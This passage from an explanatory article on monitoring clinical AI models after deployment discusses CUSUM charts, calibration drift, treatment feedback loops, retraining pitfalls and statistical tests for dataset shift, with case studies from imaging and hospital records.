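| 3 | 46 | 9 | 438 | 88 |
| 4 | 68 | 14 | 1,352 | 270 |

The true figures are somewhat higher because the approximation leaves out overshoot, the amount by which the sum usually jumps past the limit. Raising the limit from 3 to 4 adds about five weeks of delay and triples the time between false alarms, which many hospitals would consider worthwhile.

If 3% of inpatients develop the condition, a hospital needs about 170 admissions a week to have five confirmed cases. Of the 46 cases that occur before the alarm, the model misses about nine, compared with four or five at the old rate. If the labels take another month to arrive, the alarm comes after more than 13 weeks, and by then the model has missed about 13 patients.

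In this form the chart treats all cases alike, so an influx of harder cases, like the one that may explain AAPHelp's decline in Scotland, could trigger an alarm. A risk-adjusted CUSUM corrects for this by weighting each result by how likely it was beforehand. In a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of a miss, a miss adds 0.60 if the patient's features implied a 10% chance of one, but only 0.29 if they implied a 50% chance. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study in radiology, uses such charts to adjust for factors such as age and sex. However, its charts track how often the AI reports a finding, not whether the finding is correct.

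### CUSUM charts in breast imaging

Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, tested CUSUM on an AI that detects breast cancer, using images from the public Emory Breast Imaging Dataset. They simulated an abrupt change of 1.5 standard deviations in the monitored measure. CUSUM detected it after an average of 5 days, with 293 days between false alarms. With about 40 samples a day and settings that kept the delay short, they expected almost no false alarms within 60 days.

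Five days is much faster than the nine weeks in the worked example, mainly because the chart tracked the share of exams that the AI called negative, which is available immediately for every patient and requires no labels. This measure can show that the AI's behavior has changed, but not whether its answers have become less accurate.

In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models* (2024), Prathapan, Samala and colleagues used 12,800 screening exams known to be negative for cancer, so they could measure the AI's specificity directly. Each of their 1,000 simulated runs began with 60 days of 100 original exams a day, followed by 60 days in which the images first passed through a noise-reducing filter, as a clinic might start to do without considering the AI. The filter raised specificity from 0.837 to 0.876, or about 1.6 standard deviations. The most sensitive monitoring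 settings detected this change in 3.1 days on average, with a false alarm about every 285 days. The strictest settings took 8.9 days and produced no false alarms in any run.

Specificity had risen, so a chart that looked only for declines would not have raised an alarm. Higher specificity is not reassuring if the AI also misses more cancers, and this experiment could not show whether it did. The researchers tracked specificity because the dataset contained few cancers.

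Small changes take much longer to detect. In one simulation, average performance fell from 0.86 to 0.83, and daily figures had a standard deviation of 0.05. The chart took 26.5 days to detect the drop with suitable settings, but 184 days with the same alarm limit and a setting meant for larger changes. Hospitals must therefore decide in advance how large a change they want to detect.

*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) applied CUSUM to sensitivity, using 200 batches of 1,000 drawn repeatedly from existing data. The chart quickly detected permanent declines, and the study also simulated shifts confined to particular groups of patients. A clinic would have to wait longer to collect enough cancers. If screening finds about five cancers per 1,000 exams, a clinic with 100 exams a day sees one cancer every two days, and it cannot count cancers that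 everyone missed until they are diagnosed later. These experiments also focused on abrupt changes, whereas AAPHelp's accuracy declined over 15 years.

### Calibration can drift while the AUROC holds

Many models output a risk instead of a yes or no, and clinicians may base decisions on the number itself. For these models a hospital should also monitor calibration. The simplest check is to add up the predicted risks of all patients in a period and compare the total with the number of events.

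Van Calster and colleagues report that EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated risk across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and actual mortality was 4.1%. By the end, predicted risk had risen to 7.6% and mortality had fallen to 2.8%. For every 1,000 patients, the initial gap was 15 deaths, or about two standard deviations, since chance alone gives the number of deaths a standard deviation of about √(1,000 × 0.056 × 0.944) = 7. The final gap was 48 deaths, or nearly six standard deviations by the same calculation. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout the decade, with no systematic decline.

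The AUROC did not change because it measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk. If surgery becomes safer and everyone's risk halves, the ranking is as good as before, but every predicted risk is twice what it should be. This affects any decision based on a risk threshold. If a model predicts twice the true risk of aggressive prostate cancer, a urologist who recommends a biopsy at a 10% risk would start recommending it at a true risk of 5%.

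Other models have shown the same pattern. Van Calster and colleagues also describe models for kidney injury built on 2003 data from US veterans' hospitals. The models' AUROC stayed at about 0.75 until 2012 while they increasingly overestimated risk. In *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, a model of severe tooth loss built on 2016 survey data had an AUROC of 0.864 that year and 0.850 in 2024, while observed cases fell from 101% of the number the model predicted to 79%.

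A hospital can find out more about the error by fitting a line between predicted and observed risks on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of the observed risk = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

Perfect calibration means an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. If only the intercept has moved, the predicted odds are wrong by the same factor for every patient. In the tooth-loss study, the intercept with the slope held at 1 went from 0.01 to −0.36, so the actual odds in 2024 were about 30% lower than the model predicted. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* used a registry of intensive care patients in Silesia from 2010 to 2020. It distinguishes level drift, which a new baseline risk can correct, from structural drift, in which the weights of the individual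 predictors no longer fit. Of 37 adjusted associations between patient factors and death, 15 changed significantly over the decade, yet the model showed only level drift because the changes partly cancelled out.

In Kopanitsa's study, calibration drifted in all four systems, often before any detectable change in how well they ranked patients. A hospital that monitors only the AUROC may therefore notice a problem late or not at all. However, a system may also predict more events than occur because staff acted on its predictions and prevented some of the events.

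### When a correct alert looks false

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. The model rates a patient as high risk for the next six hours, and the staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone. The patient's blood pressure does not become dangerously low, so the record shows an alert with no event after it. Anyone who compares predictions with outcomes will count the alert as a false alarm, and more effective treatment will lead to more of these apparent false alarms.

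The effect can be large enough to trigger the CUSUM chart described above. Suppose 100 patients would go into shock without extra treatment, and the model flags 90 of them. If treatment prevents shock in 50 of those 90, the records show 50 cases of shock, including the 10 that the model missed, so the recorded miss rate doubles from 10% to 20%. The chart will raise an alarm after about 46 recorded cases, even though the model flags the same patients as before.

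The opposite loop is more dangerous because the accuracy figures look good. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO (treatment with a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body) only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. He does not get ECMO and dies, as do others like him. When the developers retrain the model on these records, its estimate for such patients drops to 0%. Better ECMO technology might by then have saved them, but nobody would find out because none of them receive it.

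*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically which models have this effect. A model can still rank patients as well as before deployment while its use harms them, and a decline in that ability can be a sign that patients have benefited. Hospitals therefore cannot interpret accuracy after deployment unless they know what staff did with the output. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how consistently clinicians follow the recommendations. If clinicians usually follow them and the model's accuracy falls, the model may be succeeding. This measure is useful but not conclusive, because staff who still trusted a model that had really deteriorated would also follow its recommendations while its accuracy fell.

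### Retraining on altered outcomes

Developers often respond to falling accuracy by retraining the model on recent data. If those data include patients the model helped save, the new version learns that a dangerous pattern of symptoms is often followed by a good outcome.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems in New York and Boston. For a model that predicts death after admission to intensive care, they divided the Boston data into ten consecutive periods and set the alert threshold to catch 90% of deaths. They trained the model on one period and simulated its use in the next. In that second period, they changed the recorded outcome from death to survival for a share of the patients whom the model had correctly flagged. Then they retrained the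 model and repeated the procedure.

One round of retraining reduced the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and the specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, even at the lowest rate, where 5% of correct alerts saved a life. In the version published in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

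A tool that changes patients' outcomes can also make other models less accurate. Vaid and colleagues simulated a tool that prevents kidney injury, which often precedes death. They then trained a new model to predict death from the resulting records. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When half of the tool's correct alerts worked, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the records. The new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54, while its AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83.

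The size of these losses depends on the simulation's assumptions. In the main results, the researchers not only simulated lives saved by alerts but also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly judged to be safe, on the theory that staff might pay less attention to them. Averaged over all rounds of retraining, specificity fell by 12 percentage points when 5% of correct alerts prevented a death and by 19 points when 50% did. The added deaths may explain why so much of the loss appeared even at the 5% rate. Deaths among patients who looked healthy are hard to predict, and a threshold that must catch 90% of all deaths has to drop a long way to include them. The simulation is good evidence that feedback can damage a retrained model, but it cannot show how much damage a real hospital should expect.

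Retraining does not always do harm. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, applied a CUSUM chart to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. A frozen version set off an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. However, the data came from a multicenter research group, so the model's predictions had probably not influenced the patients' treatment.

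Missing labels can distort retraining. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers a system that observes outcomes only for the people it selects, much as a hospital gets biopsy results mainly for the patients it refers. The paper proves that a model retrained only on those people can end up arbitrarily far from the model that complete labels would produce, even if its predictions have no effect on outcomes.

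### Remedies and the objections to them

Vaid and colleagues tested two remedies before retraining. One removed the patients whose care the model had changed, and the other kept them but added a variable that marked them. In the simulation of repeated retraining, these remedies mostly restored the model's precision-recall score but not its specificity. In the simulation of a new model trained after an older tool, they made no noticeable difference at high intervention rates. The patients removed are also mostly high-risk, so the remaining data no longer represent the people for whom the model matters most.

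Feng, Gossmann and colleagues show that a hospital can monitor a model using only untreated patients, by checking whether those with a predicted risk of, say, 20% have the event 20% of the time. The AUROC among untreated patients is misleading because few of them are at high risk. The check is valid if treated and untreated patients with the same predicted risk would have done equally well without treatment, or if the difference between them stays constant. Neither condition is easy to verify, and the first can fail if a nurse's unrecorded impression that a patient looks ill influences treatment. The method also has less data to work with as staff come to trust the model. If they treat nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, hardly any untreated patients remain in that range, and a decline in the model's performance there can go unnoticed for a long time.

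Another approach gives more weight to high-risk patients who go untreated. If one in ten goes untreated, each of them counts as ten patients. The hospital must know the probability of treatment for every kind of patient, so it needs a period of observation before monitoring starts. The weights also become unstable when almost everyone is treated. If only one patient in 100 goes untreated, a single bad outcome counts as 100.

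Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues compared several such methods in twelve simulated scenarios. Their model predicted readmission, and doctors could respond by scheduling an early follow-up appointment. After 500 patients, the true risk suddenly rose, either for everyone or for one group. A naive chart that ignored the appointments was the fastest to raise an alarm when the risk rose for everyone, but among the slowest in other scenarios. Its speed was partly luck, because the appointments had already lowered the positive predictive value and pushed the chart toward an alarm.

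Of the methods that accounted for treatment, the most consistent one checked whether predicted risks were more extreme than the observed rates in any of several groups of patients. It needs no weights and no preliminary observation period. Feng and colleagues consider it a reasonable choice for their example, but they note that it doesn't produce a familiar measure such as the positive predictive value, and that an alarm may only mean the model was poorly calibrated for a small group from the start. Unless doctors assign the treatment at random, the method also assumes that the record contains every factor that influences both their choices and the outcome.

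The model in these simulations estimated risk separately with and without the appointment. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend this type of model, which they call prediction under intervention, because treating a patient then no longer makes the prediction look wrong. Developers would ideally build such models from randomized trials, but these exist for few of the treatments in question. If they use ordinary records, they have to assume they have measured everything that distinguishes treated from untreated patients.

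A hospital could avoid that assumption by assigning treatment partly at random, but it would then sometimes withhold care from patients whom an apparently reliable model flags as high-risk. In the readmission simulations, randomization sped up detection when the change affected patients with an appointment, who were few without randomization, but slowed it when the change affected those without one. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses interventions to test whether predictions influence the outcome at all.

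Researchers can also randomize whole wards or hospitals to work with or without the model and compare how patients fare. This measures directly whether the model helps, so prevented events that look like false alarms don't distort the result. Balcarcel and colleagues object that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model or the patients may have changed. The trials can establish that a model was worth introducing, but they are too slow for monitoring.

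Most of these methods require a record of which predictions staff saw and what they did next. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking the patients whom predictions affect. Such a log would still leave some doubt about whether an alert changed care, because a doctor who gives antibiotics ten minutes after an alert may have been about to do so anyway. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists distinguishing dataset shift from the effects of a model's own success as a problem that needs new methods.

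## Detecting changes in the data without outcomes

Outcomes arrive late, and the AI may already have altered them. The inputs and the model's outputs are available immediately, so a hospital can check each week whether its data still resemble data from a period when the model worked. This check can give an early warning, but it cannot show whether the predictions are right.

Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, write the check as a single condition:

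distance(P_ref, P_cur) > ε

P_ref is the distribution of the data in a reference window, P_cur is the distribution in a recent window, and ε is the distance between them above which the monitor raises an alarm. The hospital has to choose the two windows, the data to compare, the measure of distance and ε.

### Choosing the windows and the data

The log of the silent run is the natural reference window. If the current window is short, it contains few patients, so only large changes can be distinguished from chance variation, but lengthening it delays the alarm and mixes new data with old.

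For health records, the hospital can compare the raw inputs field by field, checking things like age, potassium or the share of patients with no lactate result. This does not work for images, because a single pixel means little. But medical images come with metadata, such as the scanner model, the angle of the view and the patient's sex. CheXstray, a monitoring system for chest X-ray AI that Guan and colleagues describe, compares this metadata, features of the images and the model's outputs with a reference dataset. It combines the results into one drift score, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. Metadata can also expose some faults without statistics. In the silent trial of the kidney ultrasound model, a check of the file format would have revealed that the files had changed from JPEG to PNG.

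The simplest choice is to compare the model's outputs, which the hospital already stores. To compare the images themselves, the hospital needs an encoder, a neural network that reduces each image to a list of numbers (its representation) so that similar images get similar numbers. The monitored AI has its own encoder, but that encoder keeps mainly what matters for the diagnosis. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) recommend encoders trained without diagnostic labels, which keep more of the other detail in the image.

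### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

This test compares one number per patient, such as age. F_ref(z) is the share of patients in the reference window with a value of z or less, and F_cur(z) is the same share in the current window. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_cur(z)|

If 30% of the reference patients and 40% of the current patients are under 50, and the gap is no larger at any other age, D is 0.10. With n reference patients and m current patients, chance alone pushes D above the following limit about 5% of the time:

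1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

For 2,000 reference patients and 500 current ones, the limit is 0.068, so a gap of 10 percentage points triggers an alarm. The limit shrinks as the windows grow, falling to 0.019 with 10,000 patients in each. A large hospital may therefore also want to set a minimum distance, for the same reason it needs a tolerance τ when it monitors accuracy.

For categorical variables such as scanner model, the chi-squared test makes the same comparison. It sums (observed − expected)² / expected over all categories in both windows, where "expected" is the count if both windows had the same mix of categories.

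### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many numbers per patient at once, so it suits image representations. It starts from a kernel, a formula for how similar two patients are. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, a comparison of methods for detecting dataset shift, use

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two lists of numbers and σ is the median distance in the data. Identical patients have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0. Then

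MMD² = (average k between two reference patients) + (average k between two current patients) − 2 × (average k between a reference and a current patient)

If the average similarity is 0.60 between patients within each window and 0.55 between patients from different windows, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.10. If the windows have the same distribution, the expected value is zero.

A permutation test shows whether 0.10 is more than chance would produce. The software pools the two windows, splits the patients at random into two new groups of the same sizes, and recalculates MMD². It repeats this, say, 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of the random splits give 0.10 or more, the difference is significant at the 5% level. If a patient has several images, they must stay together in these splits. A mammography exam usually has four images, and Roschewitz and colleagues shuffled whole exams because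 treating the four as independent would cause extra false alarms.

### A classifier that tells old data from new

A hospital can also train a separate classifier to predict which window an image comes from. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes this strategy as simple but relatively unexplored. The hospital trains the classifier on half the images from each window and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, and its accuracy will be close to 50%. With 500 test images from each window, the accuracy of guessing has a standard deviation of √(0.25 / 1,000) = 1.6 percentage points, so anything above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

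This method requires only the dates of the images, not diagnoses. The hospital can also look at the images that the classifier most confidently assigns to the new window, which may give a first clue to what changed. However, each comparison requires training a new classifier on data from the suspect period.

### Tests on the model's outputs

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia model built on data in which 0.1% of patients had the disease. For months it flags about 0.1% of patients, but in January it flags 5%. Since the model is the same, its inputs must have changed. Their method, black box shift detection, compares the model's outputs from the two periods with an ordinary statistical test such as Kolmogorov-Smirnov. If the model gives a probability for each of C diagnoses, the hospital runs C tests, one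 per diagnosis.

In a pure prevalence shift, this is enough. For a model that either flags a patient or does not, the share flagged is the denominator of the formula for positive predictive value:

share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Sensitivity and specificity stay constant because the disease looks the same as before, so the share of patients flagged changes if and only if the prevalence does. The exception is a model whose sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1, as they would if it guessed at random. Lipton and colleagues prove a version of this result for any number of diagnoses. Their proof requires every condition among the new patients to have occurred in the training data, so it does not cover a new disease.

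The hospital can also solve the equation for the prevalence. The model in the worked example on positive predictive value (sensitivity 80%, specificity 90%) flagged 17% of patients at a prevalence of 10%. If the share flagged rises to 24% and nothing else has changed, the prevalence is now (0.24 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 20%. But a new scanner that lowered the specificity to 82% would also raise the share to 24%, even if the prevalence stayed at 10%.

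Tests on a model's outputs are poor at detecting changes that do not affect the diagnosis. Roschewitz and colleagues simulated shifts in X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. Output tests were clearly the best at detecting changes in prevalence, but they detected changes in the share of women among chest X-ray patients less than 5% of the time, no better than chance. With 250 mammography exams, they detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while tests on representations detected at least 80%, unless the encoder was untrained. The researchers therefore run both tests and correct for the number of comparisons.

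None of these methods can detect pure concept drift, because they compare only inputs or outputs calculated from inputs. If a new treatment halves the risk of patients whose recorded data look the same as before, neither the inputs nor the model's outputs change.

### Multiple testing

Suppose a hospital tests 20 unrelated features every week at the 5% level. Even if nothing ever changes, it can expect 20 × 0.05 = 1 false alarm a week. The chance of at least one in a given week is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

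The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 features, the level for each is 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, and the chance of a false alarm in any week is at most 5%. That still allows an average of 2.6 false alarms a year. To bring the average down to one, the hospital would have to test each feature at about 0.001. In the age example, this would raise the limit for D from 6.8 percentage points to just under 10, so the hospital would miss some changes it would otherwise have found.

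Clinical features are usually related. Creatinine and urea, for example, tend to rise together, so false alarms come in clusters, and the correction for multiple tests is stricter than it needs to be. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised to find that separate tests with this correction did about as well as a single MMD test on all the numbers together.

Repetition over time complicates matters further. Many systems move a 14-day window forward one day at a time, so consecutive windows share 13 days, and a single odd day can set off alarms for two weeks. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, avoid windows altogether. Before each new observation, a program uses the earlier ones to choose a feature that it expects to have increased, such as blur in an image. It bets part of a running total M on this guess:

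M_new = (1 + M_old) × (1 + λr)

Here r is the new observation's score for that feature minus the average score in a sample of old data, and λ is the size of the bet. If nothing has changed, r averages zero, so M grows by an average of one unit per observation. With an alarm limit of 1,000, the average time to a false alarm is therefore at least 1,000 observations, however often the program changes its guess. This guarantee is approximate because the sample of old data is finite, but 30 old observations were enough in the experiments.

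Being able to change the guess is useful for text and images, where nobody can list every possible change in advance. A narrow measure may miss changes it wasn't designed for, while a broad one covers more but reacts more slowly. On three datasets, including one from an AI tool that drafts clinical notes, the adaptive method detected shifts faster than fixed measures at the same false-alarm rate.

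### Retinal images

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, compared three tests on 130,486 retinal images from 31,805 patients in California. The monitored AI graded diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. The researchers simulated shifts by filling the current window with a single subgroup, such as women or images of the lowest acceptable quality, and counted how often each test raised an alarm at the 5% level. The table shows the detection rates for two of the tests, the classifier and MMD with a trained kernel, each trained on 1,000 images.

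| Current window contains only | Test | 50 current images | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | Classifier | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| | MMD | 26% | 40% | 100% |
| Images of the lowest acceptable quality | Classifier | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| | MMD | 12% | 15% | 42% |
| Women | Classifier | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| | MMD | 9% | 12% | 18% |

The third method, Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the AI's outputs, matched the classifier at detecting patients with other eye diseases but was weaker at detecting most other shifts. Its advantage is that it needs no training on new data.

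Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal image, and the classifier needed 30,000 training images to detect 79% of the shifts to women only. Missing this shift would have done little harm, since the AI was about equally accurate for women and men. The classifier needed only 100 training images and about 50 test images from each window to detect a shift to images too poor to interpret.

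Shifts toward rare groups were easier to detect. Around 70% of the images came from Latin American patients, so a window with only these patients resembled the reference data. The classifier needed 2,000 training images to detect nearly all shifts to Latin American patients, but only 100 for shifts to White patients.

These detection rates are optimistic for most hospitals, because patient populations usually change less abruptly and completely than a switch to only women. When Koch and colleagues only increased the share of low-quality images, every test detected fewer shifts, although the classifier's detection rate fell least.

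The results also seem to contradict those of Rabanser and colleagues, who found that tests on outputs worked best overall. They used handwritten digits and small photographs, and many of their simulated shifts, such as rotating the image, were likely to affect the classification. Their classifier test did badly with 100 or fewer new images and improved as the number grew. Tests on outputs are therefore a sensible default for a hospital with few images, and a classifier test is worth the effort when there are thousands.

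### Chest X-rays and the arrival of COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a real shift using 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, and an AI that looked for 14 findings. They drew 500 X-rays from each of two 30-day periods, with 30 days between them, and moved both periods forward through the pandemic. When too few patients came in, they lengthened the periods.

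The AI's average AUROC barely changed during the first wave of COVID-19. But an MMD test on image representations and outputs together signalled a change when COVID-19 arrived and another when the first wave ended, though with a delay. The second signal is partly a product of the design, because the reference period also moved, which made the return toward normal look like a new change. The researchers did not correct for multiple tests, so a single result crossing the 5% significance threshold is weak evidence. The case for a real shift depends on the signals matching the known dates of the wave.

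In further experiments, they replaced part of the current sample with patients from one group. When they substituted men into samples of 500 X-rays, the p-value never fell below 0.1. With 4,000 X-rays it fell below 0.05, but only after they had replaced 40% of the sample. This hospital system takes about a month to collect 4,000 X-rays, while a clinic that takes 20 a day would need 200 days.

Sensitivity also varied between groups. Replacing 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. This is partly because young adults made up only 6% of patients, so the replacement nearly doubled their share, to about 11%. Older patients already made up 62%, and replacing 30% of the sample raised their share to only 73%. That is still a larger increase in percentage points, however. Rarity also doesn't explain why the tests detected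 an increase in inpatients (57% of patients) more easily than one in outpatients (19%). Kore and colleagues could not explain the pattern and worry that such monitoring may protect some groups better than others.

### Seven hospitals in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards between 2010 and 2020. Their model took 91 inputs, including laboratory tests and imaging reports, and predicted every 24 hours whether a patient would die in the hospital within two weeks. After trying several detectors on artificial shifts, they chose a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test on the model's outputs.

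The detector found shifts between age groups, between patients admitted from nursing homes and other patients, and when a model was moved from community hospitals to academic ones. It found none between men and women. It also raised an alarm when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (a marker of blood clots).

Surprisingly, the detector found no shift when two of the hospitals switched to the high-sensitivity troponin test in February 2015. Finlayson and colleagues use the same change to show how new technology can mislead a model. The detector probably missed it because it compared only the model's outputs. If troponin had little weight among the 91 inputs, or if few patients had the test, the predictions would barely have changed. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the troponin values themselves might well have detected the switch,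 but whether the hospital would want that alarm depends on whether the model still worked.

Whether the researchers detected a shift during the pandemic depended on the time window they used. They found no significant shift when they compared the whole COVID-19 period with earlier data. When they used a 14-day window, chosen because the average stay was just under two weeks, they found one in April 2020, during Ontario's first lockdown.

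They then simulated 18 months of use, from March 2019 to August 2020, to find out when to update the model. In one strategy, they retrained it at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. In the others, they retrained it after an alarm, using either the most recent 7 to 270 days of data or everything collected so far. Updating after alarms worked better than updating on a schedule. The best settings were an update every 120 days with the previous 60 days of data, an alarm threshold of p < 0.01, and 1,000 hospital encounters per test. Longer training made the model overfit the new data and forget older patterns. Training on all encounters also worked better than training only on those that the model had predicted correctly or had flagged.

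Subasri and colleagues report that the updated model's AUROC was 0.44 higher than a locked model's during the pandemic. That difference is hard to believe and may be a misprint. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the locked model would have had to drop to 0.56 or less, and the model's AUROC had been between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups they list. An improvement is more credible than one of this size. The researchers also caution that other hospitals would have to find their own settings. The alarms required no outcomes, but the retraining did, so a hospital that adopts this approach still has to collect them.

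### A change of diagnosis codes

In October 2015, the US switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the diagnosis codes, which provides another real test. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, analyzed 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, 2.9% of which ended in death. They merged the old and new codes into common chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system, so that a change of labels alone would not register as a shift.

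Their method measures the distance between every pair of years and draws a map on which similar years lie close together. The *dashi* software, a later tool by Fernández-Narro and colleagues, uses the Jensen-Shannon distance for this. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

√[½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)]

where KL(P‖M) is the average of log₂(P/M) over the values in P. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the share of admissions with a certain code rises from 10% to 20%, the distance is 0.12.

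On the map, the years formed two clusters that separated around 2014 and 2015. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict death using data from each of the 12 years, then tested each model on all the other years. The models generally did best on years from their own side of the switch. The share of patients who died was stable, so prevalence shift did not explain this pattern. Merging the codes had not removed the break, apparently because staff used the new codes differently.

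The link between the data and the models' performance was statistically significant (p between 0.02 and 0.03 for one type of model), but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the test treats the 12 years as independent. Any two things that change steadily over a decade would split into early and late years in the same way. A record's estimated year can also be off by a year, because the database groups admissions into three-year periods to protect privacy. Fernández-Narro and colleagues consider this their study's biggest limitation. The method is useful for choosing which years of data to train on, but it maps whole years, so it is too slow to serve as an alarm.

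### Sample sizes and small subgroups

The number of patients a hospital needs to detect a change depends more on the change than on the test. A few dozen images can reveal a broken camera, while a moderate change in the mix of patients may take thousands. Using tests on model outputs, Rabanser and colleagues detected 47% of all their simulated shifts with 100 new images and 70% with 1,000. With 200 images, they detected 70% of shifts that affected every image but only 28% of those that affected one in ten. Even with 10,000 images, they detected only 66% of the shifts that affected one in ten.

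This follows from the formulas. Suppose the data change completely for 5% of patients, perhaps because one clinic has bought a new device, and stay the same for everyone else.

- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap D can be at most 5 percentage points, which is below the limit of 6.8 for windows of 2,000 and 500 patients.
- MMD² is proportional to the square of the group's share, so it is 0.05² = 1/400 of what it would be if all patients had changed in this way.
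- Even the best possible classifier would recognize only the changed patients and would have to guess for the rest. Its accuracy would be at most 52.5%, just below the limit of 52.6% for 1,000 test images.

Tests on the model's outputs can do no better, and they do worse if the change hardly affects the predictions. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate clinical AI, recommends monitoring subgroups separately for this reason. In the example, 100 of the 2,000 reference patients and 25 of the 500 current ones belong to the group. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on this group alone has a limit of 30 percentage points, so it would very probably detect a complete change. If the hospital monitors ten such groups and corrects for the multiple tests, the limit rises to 39 points, and the test would still miss a moderate change until more patients arrived.

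Separate monitoring still misses groups that nobody recorded, which Koch and colleagues describe as a common problem. For changes that affect few patients, Rabanser and colleagues suggest outlier detection, which checks each new case against the old data. This works if the new device produces images unlike any in the reference window. If the clinic instead starts referring more patients of a kind the hospital has always seen, each image looks normal by itself, and the change can only be detected by comparing whole groups of cases.

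## Judging whether a detected change does harm

When COVID-19 reached Mississauga, a drift test on chest X-rays raised an alarm, although the AI's average AUROC barely changed. Such an alarm can mean that the data have changed, that the change has altered the model's outputs, or that a stated measure of performance has worsened. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) separates these three meanings and shows that evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

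Concept drift can also do harm without any visible change in the inputs or outputs. Whether a change is harmful depends on the performance measure. The violet ink cut the melanoma classifier's specificity by nearly half but lowered its AUROC only slightly.

### Two chest X-ray classifiers under 30 conditions

Badea and colleagues compared two public classifiers with the same architecture, one trained on the CheXpert dataset and the other on MIMIC-CXR. They ran both on X-rays from a third source, the NIH, and checked the results on five findings, such as an enlarged heart. Then they altered the images in ten ways, including brightness, blur, rotation and a covered center, each at three strengths. This gave 30 conditions, or 60 combinations of condition and model.

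Two monitors used the MMD test to detect changes between 200 reference images and 200 current ones. One compared the model's internal representations of the images, compressed from 1,024 numbers to 64, and the other compared the model's five output scores.

The most informative experiment left the images alone and changed the representation directly. The last layer of each classifier calculates its scores from the 1,024 numbers, h, with fixed weights W and constants b:

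scores = W h + b

If a score were 2h₁ + h₂, raising h₁ by 1 and lowering h₂ by 2 would leave it unchanged. With 1,024 numbers and only 18 scores, many such changes are possible. The researchers took the direction in which the images naturally varied most, removed the part that affected any score, and shifted every image's representation along what remained. They used three shift sizes in both models.

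The representation monitor raised an alarm all six times. The output monitor never did, because the outputs were identical to 13 decimal places. An alarm can therefore be right about a change in the data even when no prediction has changed. The changes were not unusually large, since their MMD values fell within the range that the altered images produced.

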